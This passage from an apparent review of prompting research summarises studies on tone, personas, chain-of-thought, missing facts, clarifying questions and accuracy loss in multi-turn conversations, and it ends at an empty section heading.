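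### Why one run can mislead

In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times in each of several tones. It averaged 89.04% with rude prompts and 88.70% with polite ones, a difference of about two questions. Single runs varied far more, from 88.07% to 89.82% for rude prompts and from 88.25% to 89.65% for polite ones. Across the 100 possible pairings of a rude run with a polite run, the rude run scored higher in 62, the polite run scored higher in 29, and the two tied in nine. A researcher who ran each version once could easily have concluded that politeness helps, although the averages show no clear difference. *Mind Your Tone* (2025), however, reported that models answered multiple-choice questions better when prompts were rude.

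A test with too few questions can mislead in the same way. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested models on the entrance exam for American law schools. On 77 questions, one small model scored 53.2% with a plain prompt and 70.1% when told to reply with only a letter. On 1,037 questions, its scores were nearly the same, 63.2% with the plain prompt and 62.7% with the letter-only prompt.

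A change in wording can also affect accuracy on individual questions without changing the average. For *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, the first of the Wharton School's Prompting Science Reports, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini difficult science questions 100 times per prompt. On individual questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by up to 60 percentage points between "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o did better with the polite wording on some questions and with the command on others, and the differences balanced out over the whole set.

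The 60-point gap was the largest of many comparisons, but with 100 runs of each version, chance alone would rarely produce a gap much above 20 points. So the wording did change some answers, though nobody could have predicted in which direction. A user who rewords a failed request and gets a good answer may have been lucky with that question, and has little reason to expect the same phrase to work on the next one.

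### A weak prompt and a fuller one

Politeness adds no information needed for the task, but other changes to a prompt do. The table shows what the manager of a block of flats could add to the prompt "Write a notice about the lift repair."

| Addition | What it supplies | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Anyone who can't use the stairs should phone us by 5 March." | Goal | The notice informs people but asks nothing of them |
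| "It's for the residents, many of them over 70." | Audience | The tone suits an office or a contractor |
| "The lift will be out of use from 9 to 13 March. Our number is below." | Source material | The notice has blanks or invented dates |
| "Under 100 words. Don't promise that the work will finish on time." | Constraints | The notice is too long, or makes a promise the manager can't keep |
| "Match the style of last year's notice, pasted below." | Example | The style is generic |
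| "You are an expert copywriter. Please think step by step. My job depends on this." | Nothing about the notice | |

The first five additions also give the manager something to check the draft against. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, recommend stating the task, the audience and the limits, but adding background only where it would change the output. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), drawing on earlier research into programming with AI, reports that vague prompts produce generic code, while very specific ones can constrain the model too much.

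### Removing one necessary fact

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of leaving one fact out of a question. They took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models (ones anyone can download), including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered both versions.

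| | Complete question | Key fact removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or gave no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Errors among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The models asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete questions, so they didn't give more wrong answers overall. But the answers they did give were more likely to be wrong. In the 469 cases where a model answered both the complete and incomplete versions of a question, 97 answers went from right to wrong when the fact was missing and only 20 went from wrong to right, so the drop in accuracy wasn't only due to which questions the models answered.

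The replies gave users little warning. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions named the person or thing the model had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing.

Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. With those questions excluded, the error rate rose from 34.1% to 48.8%. The researchers also told the models to answer concisely and turned their reasoning down or off, which may have discouraged the models from asking questions. They tested no commercial systems. But few people would open a chat with a question as obviously incomplete as "Of which tribe was this chief?", and omissions in real prompts are often harder to spot. Which?'s question about travel insurance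 looked complete even though it didn't mention Britain, and a model may be less likely to query a question like that.

### Prompts for code

Software is one of the few fields with enough studies of prompts to review. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies, 14 of which examined features of the prompt, such as meaningful function names, comments describing what the code should do, and security instructions. Prompts that spelled out requirements and constraints and gave examples tended to produce more accurate and secure code. Vague prompts were associated with wrong, incomplete or insecure code.

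Some studies fed error messages or reports from code-checking tools back into the prompt, which could also improve the code. The user couldn't have put this information in the first prompt, because the faults didn't exist until the model wrote the code.

The review doesn't estimate how much a better prompt helps on average, because the studies measured quality in too many different ways. Many also tested tools that are now outdated, such as GPT-3.5 and early versions of GitHub Copilot. Even a perfect programmer can't meet a requirement that nobody has mentioned, so the general finding will probably hold for newer tools too.

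### Threats and bonuses

Later Prompting Science Reports tested incentives, personas and step-by-step reasoning, as other teams have. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested incentives on three recent commercial models. The models had to label people's occupation, age, country and gender using only a short text. Some texts gave a celebrity's name and said only that the person had joined a choir, so the correct label was "cannot determine".

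GPT-5.6 Luna often supplied the missing occupation from memory. It gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it gave the same occupation to someone with an invented name. Warning that inaccurate annotators would be removed from the project raised the rate of these unsupported labels by 8.7 points. Offering a bonus for every specific label raised it by 12.4 points, but the bonus also signals that the user prefers any definite label to "cannot determine", so it doesn't test pressure alone.

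A user would have had trouble catching these mistakes because 98.6% of the unsupported labels were true of the celebrity, so looking them up would have seemed to confirm them. Adding real information to the prompt did help. A sentence reminding the model that the person might share a celebrity's name but was someone else eliminated the unsupported labels, though it caused some problems with labelling gender.

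### "Act as an expert"

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personas on 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles, from cardiologist to software architect. GPT-4o mini, an old model, answered each question with no role, with a general instruction such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", and with a more detailed role that software picked to fit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt produced them.

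| Prompt | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| Role picked by text similarity | 3.90 | 4.51 | 3.99 | 4.35 |
| Role picked by similarity, then by an AI model | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.38 |

The averages barely differ because the personas made answers deeper but less clear. On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, the best persona method averaged slightly higher than the prompt with no role (4.40 against 4.38). On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, it averaged lower (4.32 against 4.44). Personas did better in medicine and psychology, while the plain prompt did better in finance, law, science and technology.

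The researchers wrote the questions themselves, and an AI judge may mistake jargon and length for depth. If it does, the personas' small advantage on advice could disappear with human readers. The detailed roles made answers longer and more professional in tone but no more accurate. Longer explanations made people more confident in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, so asking for an expert might also make errors harder to catch. Xiao and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no human readers.

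Users can also tell the model who they are. In another part of their study, Sadi and colleagues found that answers to medical questions averaged 188 words for an anonymous user, 259 for a patient, and 268 for a physician or a researcher. They didn't measure whether the longer answers were better.

### "Think step by step"

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) traces the method to 2022, when Wei and colleagues improved models' answers by showing the models worked examples. Kojima and colleagues then found that a short phrase could have a similar effect. How much the phrase helps today depends on how the model would respond without it.

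Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 29 open-weight models under 24 prompt templates. Each model answered every question in three ways: reasoning step by step, responding to a prompt that asked for the final answer alone, and continuing from opening words written by the researchers, who cut it off after 16 tokens to leave no room for reasoning. Asking for the answer alone often failed. On school mathematics questions, the models wrote long replies a third of the time even when the prompt said "Do not show any working under any circumstances".

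The team also tested Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, on competition mathematics with its built-in reasoning switched off. Step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over the forced short answers but by only 2.7 points over a request for the answer alone. The first figure shows how much written reasoning is worth. The second is closer to what a user gains by asking for it, because Qwen4-Max gave long replies to 79% of the questions anyway. If *w* is the share of long replies, then roughly

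gain from asking = (1 − *w*) × gain from reasoning = 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points,

which is close to the 2.7 that the team measured. Most users don't forbid working at all, so they probably gain even less. The flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default and no longer let users switch it off.

Adding examples to a prompt can lower accuracy. When Ariel and colleagues put five solved problems in the prompt, showing only the answers, the share of long replies to school mathematics questions fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Accuracy fell by 5.67 points on average compared with just asking for the answer. The examples showed the models a reply format with no reasoning. So added information can still hurt if it also sets a format the user didn't intend.

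### Whether wording matters less for newer models

Ku's law-exam results are the best evidence that a prompt's wording can have little effect on accuracy. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with a plain prompt, 98.6% when told to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and 98.6% when told to reply with only a letter. Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, Ku could rule out differences of more than two points. Turning off the models' reasoning lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, so the reasoning mattered much more than instructions about it. But scores this high leave almost no room for a better prompt to help, and each exam question already contains all the information needed to answer it.

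In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) found large effects from prompts with no apparent connection to the task. Software generated candidate prompts built around themes such as personas and rituals, rejected any that mentioned the subject, and repeatedly kept and varied those that scored best. On new questions from seven tests, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.24% with the winning prompts and 59.79% with a standard step-by-step prompt. On the smallest of the four models tested, the winning prompts did slightly worse than the step-by-step prompt.

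No user would find such prompts by intuition, and the search for them needed questions with known answers. With the step-by-step prompt, the model scored only 33% on one set of mathematics problems, which is low for a model of this kind. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers that the marking software could read more easily. The experiment shows that irrelevant wording can still have a large effect on some models, but it gives little evidence of how much results would differ between two ordinary phrasings.

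*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that newer models depend less on carefully chosen examples, but that the requested format or the available tools can still change what they do. The incentive experiment fits this conclusion, since one added sentence changed how a recent model handled missing information. Wording seems to matter least when a question is complete and has one right answer, and more when the model has to infer what the user wants.

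*When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a genetics task in which models chose which borderline genes to prioritize. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning produced different lists from the same data, even though each prompt produced much the same list every time. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been following a real difference in the instructions. Either way, a scientist who ran one prompt repeatedly would have seen stable results and no sign that a small rewording would change them.

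## Experiments that change how people write prompts

Researchers supplied the prompts in the tests above, so those tests can't show whether users can learn to write better prompts, or whether better prompts improve their work. Experiments with people can test both, but some score only the prompts. A prompt usually scores well if it fully states the goal, the audience and the limits. The output may still be no better if it would have fit those details anyway, or if the model doesn't use them.

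### An interface that makes people plan

In October 2026, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft Research examined both the prompts people wrote and the results in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They had 297 people in the United States each write two workplace briefs with help from GPT-5.3. One brief advised a city on a four-day week for its employees, and the other advised a consulting firm's client on hybrid work. Participants could send the model as many messages as they liked and edit the document themselves. Each brief ranked in the top five earned its writer £20.

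For the first brief, 153 participants had a planning aid. After they typed a request, the aid showed fields for the message, the reader, the outcome they wanted, the main objective and the scope. An AI model then generated choices of analysis, structure and issues to consider that fit the request, which appeared in a second panel. The model wrote a draft only after these steps. The other 144 participants had the same chat window and document without the panels. Nobody had the aid for the second brief.

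GPT-5.4 scored the 594 briefs from 1 to 4 on seven qualities, such as the strength of the argument and the clarity of the recommendation. The researchers first removed the formatting, because visible headings had affected the model's scores and the briefs written with the aid had more headings. Participants who had the aid scored 0.089 points higher on the first brief and 0.070 points higher on the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random brief from the aided group would score higher than a random brief from the other group about 58% of the time on the first task and 56% on the second.

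Human raters and the AI judge both scored a set of 107 briefs. The human raters scored the aided group's briefs higher by 0.44 points on the first task and 0.43 on the second, while the AI judge found differences of only about 0.07 points, which could be due to chance. The human raters thought the aided group's recommendations were much more feasible. But they read the briefs with the formatting left in, so the headings may explain part of their higher scores. The aid probably did improve the briefs, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on who judges it and whether a clear layout counts.

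| | Had the aid for the first brief | Never had it |
|---|---|---|
| First brief: minutes spent | 27.8 | 16.4 |
| First brief: mental workload (1–10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Second brief: minutes spent | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Second brief: prompt score (0–39) | 14.43 | 11.07 |
| Second brief: pasted the task wording | 36.6% | 43.8% |
| Three days later: recalled the first topic | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Three days later: recalled the second topic | 54.4% | 38.0% |

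The prompt score covers everything a participant typed to the model while writing the second brief. An AI coder rated how clearly the messages stated the goal and how well they divided the task. Anyone who pasted at least half of the task reminder or the scenario got zero, and 119 of the 297 participants did so despite the bonus. The difference in pasting between the groups could be due to chance. Among participants who didn't paste, people who had used the aid also specified more when they wrote their own prompts, averaging about 22.8 compared with 19.7 for the others.

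A zero is a reasonable effort score for someone who pastes in a whole scenario, but it can mislead as a measure of the information the model received, since the pasted text includes every fact in the scenario. The better prompts may explain why the second briefs were better, but the aid could also have taught people what a good brief contains, which would help them edit a draft whatever their prompt.

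The memory results come from the 159 participants who answered a survey roughly three days later. They only had to name the two topics they had written about, in either order. Even so, more than half of those who never had the aid failed to recall the first topic. The aided group recalled each topic more often, but the estimates are very imprecise. For the first topic, the aid could have multiplied the odds of recall by anything from 1.2 to 21.

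Participants who had the aid rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control of it. The aid also increased their workload, but only while they had it. If people judge such a tool by how it feels to use, many will probably turn it off.

Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister the experiment, so they hadn't publicly committed to their analyses in advance. This matters most for the second brief, where the difference in quality was barely statistically significant. They also compared the aid only with an ordinary chat, so a fixed checklist might have worked just as well. The second brief came in the same session as the first, which is too soon to show a lasting habit.

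### Dividing the credit for a better model

People also change their prompts without any aid, in response to what a model can do. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) measured how much these changes matter when a model improves. In December 2023, they showed each of 1,893 people a picture and asked them to reproduce it with an image generator. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3 (both are now old), without knowing which they had. Everyone wrote at least ten prompts, and the generator handled each one independently of earlier attempts.

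Software measured how closely each image matched the target. DALL-E 3 users did better by about 0.016 on this similarity score, or 0.19 standard deviations, and their prompts were 24% longer. To divide the credit, the researchers ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. The total gain then splits into two parts:

gain from the model = old prompts on the new model − old prompts on the old model

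gain from prompting = new prompts on the new model − old prompts on the new model

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by DALL-E 2 users | baseline | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (could be chance) | +0.0163 |

The better model alone therefore accounts for 51% of the gain and the changed prompts for 48% (the figures don't sum to 100% because of rounding). The longer prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, presumably because it couldn't use the extra detail. So people who use an older model may learn that detail is pointless, and they would have to unlearn this after an upgrade.

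The 48% is changed prompts' share of a fairly small improvement in image quality, not their share of image quality overall. It is also imprecise, since the published significance level implies that changed prompts could have contributed anything from under a tenth of the gain to nearly all of it.

Prompting mattered much less in a second experiment. In mid-2025, 1,857 people used the same generators to design logos from short written briefs, such as one for a brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. An AI judge compared the logos in pairs. DALL-E 3's logos scored 0.57 standard deviations higher, but only about 7% of that gain came from changed prompts, and even that could be due to chance. DALL-E 3 users again wrote prompts about 25% longer, but the longer prompts weren't noticeably better.

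Jahani and colleagues attribute the contrast to the tasks, since copying a picture has one right answer and designing a logo doesn't. Participants also started with different information. They could type in the words of a logo brief, but had to describe a picture from scratch. That would fit the evidence from tests without users, where supplying missing facts helped more than rephrasing. The experiments also used different judges and took place 18 months apart, so the task may not explain all of the contrast.

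A third group in each experiment used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt. When people were copying a picture, the rewriting cut the benefit of the newer model by 58%. It often added details or changed the phrasing, which is harmful when the user wants an exact match. For logos, it made no clear difference. Users weren't told about the rewriting, so if a careful correction had no effect, they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the rewriting or the image model was the cause.

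### Lessons in prompting

Teaching people to write prompts makes them feel more skilled, but there is only weak evidence that it improves their work. *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering* (Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment, run in April 2024 with ChatGPT-3.5, which is long out of date. Twenty-nine journalists in Switzerland took a two-hour class on techniques such as supplying examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning and refining a prompt over several attempts. Each used the chatbot to turn one medical abstract into a social media post before the class and another after it. One abstract was about psychiatric hospitalisation and the other about gun violence, and about half the journalists started with each.

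The journalists' average rating of their own expertise rose from 3.38 to 3.72 out of 7. Their rating of the chatbot's helpfulness fell from 4.93 to 4.76, which could be due to chance. An expert scored the posts for accuracy without knowing which ones came after the class, taking off points for errors and adding points for depth. Posts about hospitalisation were more accurate after the class and posts about gun violence were less accurate, but neither change was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the value of training depends on how complex the article is.

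There is a simpler explanation. Each journalist wrote about each article only once, so the "before" and "after" posts on an article came from different people. Rearranging the scores by group gives this:

| | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| Group that started with hospitalisation | −2.31 (hospitalisation) | −1.06 (gun violence) |
| Group that started with gun violence | −0.15 (gun violence) | −1.08 (hospitalisation) |

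The second group scored higher on both articles, by 1.23 points on hospitalisation and 0.91 on gun violence. The scores would look much like this if the class had no effect and the second group contained more careful writers. Averaged over the two articles, the apparent benefit of the class is only about 0.16 points.

Another 285 people rated the posts on ten criteria, including clarity and whether they would share them, and none of the ratings changed significantly. The version published in May 2026, *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering* (2026), calls the accuracy measure "domain expert perception", which is a fairer name for one expert's scores. The study had no comparison group that skipped the class, so the rise in how expert participants felt could have come from practice or from expecting the class to help.

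*Prompt Coach* (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026) tested more personal teaching on 15 professional software developers at the consulting company Accenture. Accenture built the tool, also called Prompt Coach, which reads a request for code and asks about missing details, such as what a function should do if it receives an empty list. The developers wrote prompts for three programming tasks, spent an hour improving them with the tool, and then wrote prompts for three new tasks without it.

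The 15 participants' average prompt score rose from 63.04 to 71.69 out of 100 after the session, and 13 of them improved. Their earlier prompts were clear but left out a lot. Scores for clarity didn't change, while scores for stating constraints rose from 50.5 to 66.5 and scores for handling errors rose from 52.6 to 68.7. Years of programming experience correlated only weakly with the first scores (0.11), though 15 people are too few to settle whether experience helps.

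The same GPT-4.1 set-up coached the developers and marked their prompts, so some of the gain may come from learning what scores well. With no control group, the gain could also come from an hour's practice or from easier tasks in the second round. Most importantly, Mehra and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the resulting code, although 13 of the 15 developers believed their new prompts could improve it. An improvement is plausible, because prompts that state constraints tend to produce better code, according to the review by Garousi and colleagues.

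### When the assistant asks first

An assistant can also ask for missing information before it answers, so the user doesn't have to guess what to include. But *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) found that people who had answered clarifying questions examined the reply less carefully.

The researchers wanted to plant errors that people had a reasonable chance of finding, so they first ran a pilot study with 21 participants. Each reviewed one correct answer, one that contradicted its source and one that broke a requirement the user had stated. Six people found the broken requirement, and only one found the contradiction. The main experiment therefore used only broken requirements, which participants could find by comparing the answer with a list on the same screen.

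In the main experiment, 180 people each worked on three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a group dinner. Everyone sent a prewritten request that included every requirement. Half got an answer immediately, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. The answers came from passages that the researchers had prepared with AI and checked. One of each person's three answers met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one.

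In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. A faulty answer would fit that choice but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted correct answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
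| Accepted faulty answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the planted error | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for naming the error. People who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check it. Their general trust in it was not significantly higher. They opened the sources a little less often, but that could be due to chance.

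Acceptance rose by about as much for correct answers (15 points) as for faulty ones (13 points). The questions made people more willing to accept any answer, but not clearly worse at telling good ones from bad. Some of this increase was reasonable, because people who had stated their preferences got answers that matched them, while the others got options chosen at random and more often asked for something different.

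Matching people's tastes doesn't fully explain the results, because where the error was also mattered. When it was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, participants accepted 60% of the faulty answers and named the error in only 23%. When it was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, they accepted 43% and named the error in 37%, about the same as people who had answered no questions. The danger seems to be mainly in the parts the conversation covered, where users may assume that because the assistant took their answers into account, it also got things right.

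Zheng and colleagues can't say whether this comes from answering, seeing one's own choice in the reply or already being familiar with the topic. Participants didn't have to live with the apartment or wait for the lock, so people with a real decision to make might read more carefully. To correct errors, they would also need to act on their doubts. When participants said, after learning what the errors were, that they had suspected a problem without identifying it, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 90% of the time.

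### What a better request leaves unchecked

A fuller request helps most with things only the user knows, such as who will read a brief or which of two acceptable locks they would prefer. It doesn't guarantee the model will comply, and people in the clarifying-question experiment often failed to notice when the output broke a requirement, even with the full list in front of them. Factual errors are even harder to spot, because a list of requirements gives the user nothing to check facts against. The Microsoft experiment scored the credibility of the evidence in each brief but included no planted errors, so it can't show whether people who plan more also check more.

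Better requests can still reduce the number of faulty answers that users accept, if they prevent enough of them. Suppose 20 in 100 answers break a requirement. At the acceptance rates that Zheng and colleagues measured, users who answered no questions would accept about 7.8 of them unchanged. Users who answered questions would accept the same number if only 15 in 100 answers were faulty (0.52 × 15 = 7.8). On these figures, clarifying questions have to prevent more than a quarter of the faulty answers before users accept fewer of them.

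Whether clarifying questions prevent errors depends on what causes them. Asking "Which country are you in?" would probably have prevented the mix-up over travel insurance in Which?'s test, but asking who will install a lock does not prevent a late delivery. The acceptance rates might also change if faulty answers were rarer, since two-thirds of the answers in this experiment broke a requirement.

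## Experiments on repeated revision

After the first reply, users can add details, ask for corrections, or tell the model to try again. Most experiments on revision simulate the user with software, so they show how models respond but not whether people would notice a bad revision.

### Details that arrive one at a time

The snowball problem that Laban and colleagues split into pieces was one of about 600 tasks. The others included writing Python functions and database queries, issuing commands to other software, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. GPT-4o mini played the user. It chose which piece to reveal next to fit the conversation, and reworded it. A conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the user had no pieces left, so that model often had several attempts.

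The researchers compared these conversations with two kinds of single message, one containing the original request and the other listing all the pieces. They ran each version ten times on 15 models, all now outdated. These are the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best at the time:

| Task | Original request | All pieces in one list | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
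| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Software commands | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower when the model got the pieces one at a time than when it got the original request. This is a relative drop, so a model that would have scored 90 scored about 55. When the model got all the pieces at once in a list, it scored 95.1% as well as it did with the original request, so splitting the tasks had lost little of the information in them.

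Laban and colleagues ran each task repeatedly. They call a model's 90th-percentile score its aptitude, and the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores its unreliability. Spreading the information over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% but raised unreliability by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points on the same task. The models could usually still do the task on a good run, but a user sees only one run, so a bad result is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

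Even splitting a task into two pieces caused the problem in the two models tested. Setting the models' randomness to its minimum made single-message results much more consistent, but left a gap of about 30 points in conversations, because a small difference in an early reply can change everything after it. The problem arises when a late detail changes the whole answer. Translation scores, however, barely changed when each message added two more sentences to translate, because a new sentence doesn't make the earlier translations wrong.

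### How an early guess survives

A conversation about the snowball problem could go wrong like this (the steps are an illustration, not a transcript):

1. The user asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. The model could ask how many snowballs he wants, but it guesses an hour.
2. The user says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The model changes its answer to three hours, which is right so far.
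3. The user adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. The model keeps its three hours and patches them. It works out that 24 snowballs melt in that time and that replacing them takes 1.2 hours, so it answers 4.2 hours.
4. But snowballs go on melting during the extra 1.2 hours, so Jay has only about 50 at the end. Starting afresh would have given the right answer, five hours.

The answer of 4.2 hours is easy to accept because the model has visibly taken the new fact into account. In the conversations they tested, Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, relied on their earlier wrong attempts and gave too little weight to messages in the middle. The models also wrote long replies full of assumptions, which they could later mistake for the user's requirements. The two reasoning models tested did no better than the others, and their replies were 33% longer on average.

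Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured how much a model's own earlier replies harm its final answer. They took completed conversations, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average. In a smaller sample, filler of the same length as the original replies helped just as much, so the benefit came from removing the content of the replies rather than from shortening the conversation.

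The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone clearly worse than the single-message version. Most replacements changed nothing, but at least one improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations. That percentage is high partly because each conversation had about six chances to improve. Old replies are therefore part of the problem, but deleting them all would fix only a little of it.

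### Is the user's meaning the problem?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models remain able to do the task but misunderstand what the user wants. They split the chance of a good answer into two factors:

P(good answer | conversation) = Σ P(intention | conversation) × P(good answer | intention)

The sum runs over everything the user might mean. The second factor, how well the model does a task it has understood, should be the same in a conversation as in a single message. The first factor gets worse in conversation because people write in fragments. For example, if a user adds a fact without commenting on the last answer, the model may take the silence as approval. When the conversation leaves the intention open, the model assumes the user wants what a typical user would want. Liu and colleagues conclude that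 larger models or better training alone can't solve this, because these only improve the model's guess about the typical user.

Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as a complete request before the main model sees it. The mediator follows rules drawn from comparing failed conversations with successful single prompts. One rule is to assume that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. The mediator reduced the losses in tests that included GPT-5.2.

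The success of rewriting supports the idea that models misread fragments. The argument about missing information is weaker because the user has revealed everything by the last message in these tests. A model that answers 4.2 hours has all the numbers it needs to answer correctly. Training also seems to help more than Liu and colleagues expected. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to wait to answer until they had enough information, using their own answers to prompts with all the information as the guide. It concluded that this could largely close the gap, but it had only about 100 test tasks of each type.

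Scores can also fall during a conversation because the questions get harder. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on 238 real exchanges between patients and physicians on Reddit, using GPT-4o to compare each reply with the physician's. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the patients' first questions and 59.0 on their second follow-ups. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with the physicians'. If GPT-5's earlier mistakes had been lowering its score, this should have helped, but its score on the second follow-ups fell further, to 50.0. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly improved, by 3.6 points.

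After a wrong reply, GPT-5 got the next one wrong 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% after a correct reply. Either one error causing another or differences in difficulty between cases could produce this pattern. Laban and colleagues' experiment controls for difficulty by using the same task in the conversation and the single message.

### How newer models do

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

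Li and colleagues' September 2026 experiment tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on much the same tasks. In 977 of 2,989 comparisons, results were clearly worse in conversation than with a single message. The size of the decline depended heavily on both the model and the task, and the models that did best with a single message did not always decline least in conversation.

The losses were smaller in a study of question answering with search. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) gave ten models 750 questions that required combining several facts. In the conversations, the user revealed one clue at a time (for example, that a show's creator also voices the cartoon character Glenn Quagmire), and the system searched for documents at each turn. Scores, which measured how closely an answer's words matched the correct answer, were 11.7% lower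 on average than when the user asked the whole question at once. Unreliability rose by 47%.

Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points out of 100 in conversation, although its results varied almost twice as much between runs. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores overall but lost 5.4 points. Llama 3.3 70B beat Gemma by 5.1 points on complete questions but did no better in conversation. How well a model answers single prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle a request that develops over several messages.

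Searching with incomplete clues caused only part of the loss. Even when searches found every document needed in both the single-question and conversation formats, the conversation answers scored 11.6 points lower.

### Starting again with one complete prompt

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to gather everything they have said into one message and start a new chat. For four of the tasks, they compared this kind of message with two ways of repeating the information without leaving the conversation:

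| How the user gives the information | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, then all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece at a time, each message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating the complete request at the end of the same chat closed about half of the gap between the conversation and the single list. The rest remained even though the model had just read everything it needed, which is a good reason to start a new chat.

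However, no user in this test had to write the combined message. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then pasting the result into a new chat. If the model has confused its own assumptions with the user's requirements, the summary may present both as instructions. Reading the summary before pasting it lets the user delete anything they never asked for.

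When a chatbot uses search, the wording of the combined message also matters. Handa and Azad found that listing all the clues in one message lowered scores by about 5.8 points compared with the original question, slightly more than revealing them one at a time (5.1 points). Many search systems match the wording of a request, and a list of clues made a worse query than a well-formed question. Restating the clues at the end of the conversation fully restored the scores for systems that first picked out names and keywords, but only partly for the others. Someone using a chatbot with search would probably get better results by rewriting the request as one clear question than by pasting in their notes.

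Laban and colleagues also advise trying again, because the same request can go well in one chat and badly in another. But a second attempt helps only if the user can tell which result is better. Running some tests may show this for code, but when comparing summaries of documents they haven't read, users may have only style to judge by.

### Repeated edits to a document

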